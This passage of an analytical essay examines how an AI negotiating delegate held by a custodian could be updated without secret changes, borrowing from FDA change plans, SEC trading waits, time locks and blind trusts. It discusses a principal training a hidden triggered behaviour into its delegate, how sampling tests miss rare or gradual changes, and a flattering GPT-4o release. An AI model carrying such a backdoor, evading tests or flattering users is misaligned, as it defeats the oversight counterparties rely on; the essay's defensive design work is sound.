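| The custodian certifies a copy that isn't running | Unannounced outside audits of the live machine | Changes between audits, and a dishonest auditor |
| An intelligence service secretly owns the custodian | Disclosure of owners, and a second custodian from a rival country | Owners who hide behind convincing fronts |
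| The host government seizes or alters the deposit | Treaty immunity and notice of compulsion | A host that breaks the treaty, or an order that forbids notice |
| The custodian goes bankrupt or loses its keys | A second site with its own keys, and recovery drills | Theft from the additional site |
| The host runs a cheaper model | Disguised tests and hardware attestation | Rare substitutions, and forged attestations |
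| Someone leaks the principal's limits | Encryption inside an enclave, and a log of everyone who reads the prompt | A flaw in the enclave, or a counterparty who infers the limits from the offers |

Dual control requires two employees to approve any access or change. It would have made Tipton's fraud harder, because he built the software, helped to maintain it and sometimes had remote access to the machines. It might not have stopped Harris, whose colleagues spread his program by doing their normal jobs. The second employee has to examine what the first one wrote, which takes time and skill.

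Rotating staff gives each new employee a chance to find what the last one did, but it also increases the number of people who have seen the principal's instructions. It doesn't remove a backdoor already in the software. Rhodes said Tipton had told him that the backdoor code would be carried over whenever someone copied the program to another machine. New staff should therefore rebuild the system from the original deposit instead of copying the one they inherit.

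An outside laboratory certified Wisconsin's new lottery generators in May 2014, and a second outside firm examined them in June 2015 and found nothing suspicious, according to CBS 58's *Wisconsin Lottery Investigating December 2007 Megabucks Lottery Draw*. A second auditor is most useful if it chooses its own date and methods. Both parties should appoint and pay the auditors, or an auditor may depend on the principal, as the custodian with one large client does.

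To warn of government compulsion, the custodian could send both sides a signed daily statement that no government has ordered it to change, reveal or stop the delegate. If the statement didn't arrive, the counterparty would treat the commitment as suspended. This would work against a secret order that forbids the custodian to speak but lets it stay silent. It might not work if a court can force the custodian to keep sending the statement. It would have been useless against Crypto AG, which was secretly owned by intelligence agencies that could rig its machines without a government order.

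Immunity that protects a deposit from the host's police can also protect a dishonest custodian. Wisconsin's investigators could take the lottery's machines as evidence, but an immune custodian could have refused to hand them over. The UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities offers a partial remedy by giving the Secretary-General a duty to waive an official's immunity if it would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the UN's interests. A custody treaty could impose a similar duty and let either side's inspectors ask for the waiver.

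Keeping a copy at a second site protects against a fire, a bankruptcy or a seizure in one country. It would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the American order covered foreign users wherever they were. The parties could instead deposit a fallback delegate built on weights that anyone can download, and agree in advance when the custodian may switch to it. The fallback might bargain quite differently, so the counterparty would need to examine it as carefully as the original.

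## How the agent could be updated without secret changes

A principal can avoid some updates by depositing a rule that already covers a change in conditions. In the earlier downturn example, the margin fell to 6 minus total output, and a delegate locked at 6 earned nothing. The lock was therefore worth having only if the chance of a downturn was below one in three.

Suppose the principal deposits and publishes the rule "produce 6 in good times and 3 in bad". In a downturn, the rival's best reply is to produce 1.5. That leaves a margin of 1.5, so the principal earns 4.5, compared with 4 if neither firm had a lock. In both good times and bad, the rule is better for the principal than having no lock, and it is better than a lock at 6 if there is any chance of a downturn.

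| Chance that demand falls | Average earnings, locked at 6 | No lock | Rule of 6 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 16.2 | 14.8 | 16.65 |
| One in three | 12 | 12 | 13.5 |
| One in two | 9 | 10 | 11.25 |

Someone has to tell the delegate which state the market is in. If the principal falsely reports a downturn to the delegate alone, the delegate and the rival each produce 3, and the principal earns 18, the same as with an honest report. But if the rival also believes the report, it cuts its output to 1.5 and the principal earns 22.5. Both firms should therefore take the figure from a source that neither controls. Having only a few settings also helps, because it limits the false figures the principal can report. Under the earlier rule "produce half of the demand figure", a false figure of 9 earned the principal 20.25 even if the rival didn't believe it.

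A rule like this works only for changes that somebody foresaw. It can't repair a security flaw or a misunderstanding in the prompt, so the parties also need a way to change the deposit itself.

### Existing rules for controlled changes

Other fields already let one party change something that others rely on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices update them under a plan the agency approved in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets company executives sell shares through preset plans. Some blockchain programs have a *time lock*, a public delay before any upgrade takes effect. American officials can put their investments in a *qualified blind trust*, which limits what they may tell the trustee.

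| Arrangement | Who may change what | Notice or waiting time | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer may make the changes that the plan lists, if they pass its tests | No fixed wait, but the FDA reviews the plan first | Users, through labels and update notes |
| Preset share-trading plan | An executive with no inside information may change the amount, price or timing of trades | 90 to 120 days for directors and officers | Investors, through the company's periodic reports |
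| Time lock | The program's administrators may replace its code | Often between two days and a month | Anyone who watches the blockchain |
| Qualified blind trust | The trustee may buy and sell, and the official may give a few kinds of general direction | No wait for trades, but an ethics office must approve an executive-branch official's messages | The official learns when an original holding has gone |

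### Medical software that changes by a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains how such a plan works:

1. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes. It might plan to retrain the model on new data from the same kinds of patients, or to accept images from another make of scanner.
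2. For each change it sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.
5. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

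The non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers test each new version against both the original device and the latest version, and that they keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. A delegate's custodian should likewise keep its test questions from the principal, who could otherwise train the delegate to pass. The guidance also includes questions for manufacturers about whether users can refuse an update and whether there is a plan for going back to an earlier version.

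The law behind these plans, 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, allows the FDA to approve a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes. This would be a sensible condition for custody too, since a counterparty shouldn't have to accept a delegate on the promise that it will be fixed later. Most changes to a plan need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Without a similar restriction in a custody arrangement, a principal could use a routine update to expand the list of updates that count as routine.

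The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original device's targets for both sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

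European law is moving in the same direction. Under the EU AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance don't need a new assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A more basic limit, described in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, and makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them.

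The FDA's approach is harder to apply to a delegate because the test results are harder to judge. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but a tougher offer may be an improvement or a breach of the commitment. The FDA also lets manufacturers run the tests, but a counterparty who suspects the principal of wanting to retune its delegate would need the custodian to run them.

### Waiting periods for executives' share sales

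Executives often know things that would move their company's share price, and American law bars them from trading on that knowledge. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, they can write a trading plan while they have no inside information and let a broker carry it out later. This is quite close to depositing a delegate, because a third party follows instructions written in advance while the person who wrote them keeps learning things they would like to act on.

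Until 2023 an executive could adopt a trading plan and make the first trade the same day. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) studied 20,595 plans from 2016 to 2020, of which 39% began trading within 60 days of adoption. When the first sale came less than 30 days after adoption, the shares trailed others in their industry by an average of 2.5% over the next six months. The gap was 1.5% for waits of 30 to 60 days and disappeared after longer waits. Plans for a single sale, about half of the sample, were followed by a relative fall however long the executive had waited. The study can't show that any particular executive used inside information, but luck seems an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

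Few outsiders could have spotted it at the time. From 2016 to 2019, filers mailed 99% of the forms that recorded these plans. The SEC kept the paper copies in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days. A custodian should therefore send notices of change directly to the counterparty and keep copies.

Since February 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a trading plan before trading under it. The wait can last up to 120 days if the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades restarts the wait. Other employees wait 30 days, according to NASPP, an association for people who manage employee share plans. The delay works because most inside information is public or out of date by the time trading starts.

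In the two-firm example, the wait only has to be long enough for the rival to respond. If the principal announces that its delegate will cut its output from 6 to 4.5, the rival raises its own from 3 to 3.75. The principal then earns about 16.9, compared with 18 if it leaves the delegate alone and 20.25 if it makes the same cut secretly. Notice removes the motive for this change, so nobody has to judge whether it is reasonable.

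The SEC's experience also shows that the power to stop a plan can become a power to edit it. Larcker and colleagues describe a drug company executive who schedules a sale for just before the results of a trial. She lets the sale go ahead if she learns that the trial is going badly, but cancels it and sells later at a higher price if the trial is going well. The rules at the time explicitly allowed this. *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) found that chief executives appear to benefit from cancelling plans selectively.

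The SEC now restricts overlapping plans, because an insider could otherwise set up several and cancel the ones that turned out badly. It also limits insiders to one single-trade plan in any 12 months, as NASPP explains. A principal could similarly deposit five delegates with different price limits and stop four of them after seeing the counterparty's first offer. To prevent this, a custody contract should allow only one delegate per negotiation.

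### Time locks and blind trusts

Code on a blockchain normally can't be changed. Developers who want to upgrade a smart contract therefore put a small fixed program in front of it, which forwards users to the current version. Whoever can redirect that program can replace the contract's code. A time lock forces them to announce the new version and wait before switching to it. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, published a time lock for its own upgrades that requires a delay of between two and 30 days. Its administrators can cancel an announced change but can't hurry it, and any change to the delay must itself wait out the existing delay.

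Such notice helps users only if they can leave in time. If an upgrade takes effect after seven days and withdrawing money also takes seven days, they have no real chance to escape it. L2BEAT, a site that assesses networks built on top of Ethereum, therefore looks at the exit window, which is the notice period minus the time a withdrawal takes. Its highest rating requires an exit window of at least 30 days for unwanted upgrades, with a faster route only for faults that the blockchain itself can prove. Likewise, ten days' notice of a change to a delegate does little for a counterparty who needs a month to find another supplier.

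A long delay can also hold up a repair. In September 2021, a faulty update to Compound let some users claim tens of millions of dollars' worth of its tokens, far more than they were due. Nobody could correct it immediately because any fix had to go through about a week of voting and waiting.

In a blind trust, an official hands investments to an independent trustee so the official can't knowingly make decisions that favor companies they own. The official may then write to the trustee only for a few purposes, such as to report a need for cash, state a general preference for income or growth, point out a new law that forbids a holding, or order the sale of an original asset that creates a conflict of interest. The official may not recommend a particular purchase.

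A custody contract could include a similar list of permitted messages. The principal could be allowed to tell its delegate that it needs a deal by June, or that a new law forbids a certain term, but not that it should reject the current offer. Unlike the beneficiary of a blind trust, who stops knowing what the trust holds as the trustee replaces the original assets, a principal usually keeps an exact copy of its delegate. It can therefore work out how a permitted message will affect the delegate.

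### When the custodian's consent is for sale

A custodian that may approve changes can approve one that defeats the purpose of the commitment. Once the rival has settled on an output of 3, switching the delegate to 4.5 is worth 2.25 to the principal. If the contract lets the principal and the custodian amend it, a custodian that cares only about money will agree to the switch for a share of the gain, without breaching the contract. A rival who foresees this won't settle on 3, so the principal pays the custodian's fee and gets very little commitment in return.

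Mathias Dewatripont found in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) that a contract with a third party can keep some of its force despite renegotiation if its two parties have different information. For example, suppose the custodian sets a price for consenting to a change without knowing whether the change is worth 2.25 or 9 to the principal, and thinks the two are equally likely. The principal would always accept a price of 2.25, but a price of 9 brings in 4.5 on average, so the custodian asks for 9. A principal that would gain only 2.25 refuses to pay and keeps its commitment.

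This is a poor basis for custody because the commitment depends on the custodian being greedy and badly informed, and it fails whenever the change is worth 9.

Requiring the counterparty's consent as well works better when the commitment is a promise that benefits the counterparty. If the two firms have agreed to produce 3 each, a switch to 4.5 raises the principal's profit by 2.25 but lowers its rival's by 4.5. No payment between them could leave both better off, so the rival will refuse.

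The commitment to produce 6 is different because it works by making the rival produce less. Once the rival's output is fixed at 3, a switch from 6 to 4.5 raises the rival's earnings from 9 to 13.5, so the rival would gladly sign. Since it knows this beforehand, it has less reason to settle on 3.

A delay that nobody can waive solves the problem in both cases, because the rival can always reset its output before the change takes effect. This is a strong reason to copy the time lock and give the custodian no discretion over the wait. Someone still has to enforce the delay, so a custodian whose staff take bribes remains a danger.

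### What tests of a new version can find

If a change affects a share *p* of cases, *n* random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find it with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests. That means about 300 for a change that affects one case in 100, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000.

Random tests are much better at catching accidents than sabotage. A fault that appears at random once in 100,000 cases matters little to most negotiations, because a delegate that answers 200 messages has only a 0.2% chance of running into it. But a principal that trained in such a change on purpose, like the backdoors described earlier, would know which message triggers it and could arrange for that message to arrive.

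Small shifts in common behavior are also hard to detect, because a delegate's answers vary even without an update. Suppose the current version makes a tough offer 20% of the time. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 300 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. For a rise to 21%, the tester needs about 26,000 from each.

A principal could exploit this by adding one percentage point with each of ten updates. Every update would probably pass a 300-answer comparison with the version before it, but the last one would probably fail a comparison with the original. The FDA's advice to test against both the previous version and the original is therefore worth copying.

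The custodian can also inspect what has changed. A change to the prompt or code is usually short enough for a person to read. Retraining may alter millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the agent's behavior will change. Retrained weights should therefore go through the slowest update process and the most testing.

### One procedure for updates

Guidance on agents that work across organisations doesn't necessarily cover this problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, discusses agents that several organisations deploy under agreed rules, where none of them can control the whole system alone. But it leaves out failures in which a human principal breaks those rules, which is what a counterparty to a custody arrangement fears.

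The procedure below would replace the earlier contract's requirement that both sides consent to almost every change. The periods are illustrative and would suit a commercial negotiation lasting several months.

1. Deposit. The two sides agree on a list of routine changes, with tests and pass marks for each. They also name the sources of any facts that the delegate's rules depend on. The counterparty must be willing to deal with the delegate even if nobody ever updates it. The custodian writes the test questions and shows them to neither side.

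2. Routine changes. The principal sends the new version to the custodian, who confirms that the change is on the list and tests it against both the original and the current version. If it passes, the custodian tells the counterparty what type of change it is, the reason, the results and the new fingerprint, without revealing the delegate's instructions. The change takes effect after 10 business days, and nobody can shorten the wait.

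3. Other changes. New goals, new price limits and amendments to the list itself need the counterparty's written consent, followed by the same wait.

4. Urgent repairs. The custodian may immediately return the delegate to the previous approved version or switch off a faulty tool. It may also install a security patch that an unconnected supplier has published for all its customers, provided it gets the patch directly from that supplier. It may install nothing else that is new. It tells both sides within an hour.

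5. Stopping. The principal may stop the delegate at any time without giving a reason, and the custodian tells the counterparty at once. Offers that the counterparty has not accepted lapse. For anything already under way, a default named in the contract applies, such as keeping output at its last level. The principal may not act in the same matter by other means for 10 business days. Only an approved version may restart.

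6. Withdrawal. The counterparty may leave without penalty during any wait or stop. If it needs more than 10 business days to make other arrangements, the contract should set a longer wait.

7. Disputes. An arbitrator with access to the files decides within three business days whether a change belongs on the list, and the loser pays the costs. The custodian keeps every version and every notice until the time limit for claims has passed.

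Under this procedure, OpenAI could have restored the earlier version of GPT-4o without waiting for anyone's consent. But the procedure doesn't allow newly written emergency fixes, so the system prompt that OpenAI wrote on the Sunday night would have had to wait. The drawback is that users would have had the flattering model for longer, unless OpenAI had switched it off.

The loss is larger when the previous version has the same fault, because the principal must then stop the delegate for at least 10 business days while the repair goes through. If this happened once in every 100 business days, a delegate that earned nothing while stopped would lose a tenth of its earnings. In the two-firm example, this would reduce the average from 18 to 16.2, barely more than the 16 the principal could earn without any lock. The procedure therefore suits only a delegate that is fairly reliable when the principal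 deposits it.

### A false emergency

Suppose the rival has settled on 3, and the principal then announces that attackers have found a flaw in its delegate and asks for an immediate repair that would also make the delegate produce 4.5. The custodian can offer only the previous version, which also produces 6. The principal's own repair would have to wait until the rival could respond to it, and by then the change would no longer be profitable.

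The principal might stop the delegate instead. If it could then set output by hand, it would choose 4.5 and earn 20.25, so stopping the delegate would have the same effect as secretly retuning it. The default in step 5 prevents this by keeping output at 6 until the rival has had time to react. In a real emergency, the default may hurt the principal. If its market had just collapsed, it would keep producing 6 for another 10 business days and earn nothing from it, unless the deposited rule already covered a downturn.

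A principal can also abuse the option to return to an earlier version. If it has one tough version and one mild version, it might report a fault whenever it wants to switch. The contract should let the custodian go back only one version and require full notice for any later move forward. Repeated stops are harder to prevent, because the principal may really be worried each time. The parties could allow two unexplained stops a year and charge the principal for any more, to discourage it from using stops as a tactic.

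### A counterparty that blocks every repair

Suppose the delegate confuses two currencies and keeps offering too much. The counterparty profits from the mistake, so it objects to every correction. If the parties have listed corrections of such errors as routine changes, the counterparty can't veto them. The principal stops the delegate at once, and the correction takes effect after 10 business days. The counterparty can claim that the correction isn't routine, but the arbitrator rules within three days, before the wait ends, so a baseless objection doesn't delay the correction.

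The counterparty can still veto changes that are not on the list. How it uses that veto depends on how the commitment affects its profits. If the firms have agreed to produce 3 each, both earn 18, and both would go back to 16 if the arrangement collapsed, so a rival that blocked a necessary repair would hurt itself.

But if the delegate is fixed at 6, the rival earns 9, and would earn 16 if the principal gave up the lock. The rival therefore has an incentive to refuse all repairs in the hope that the principal will withdraw the delegate. A principal making this kind of commitment should not give its rival any veto. It could instead let an arbitrator approve repairs that are not on the list. Because of the compulsory wait, the rival would know that no such repair could take effect before it had time to respond.
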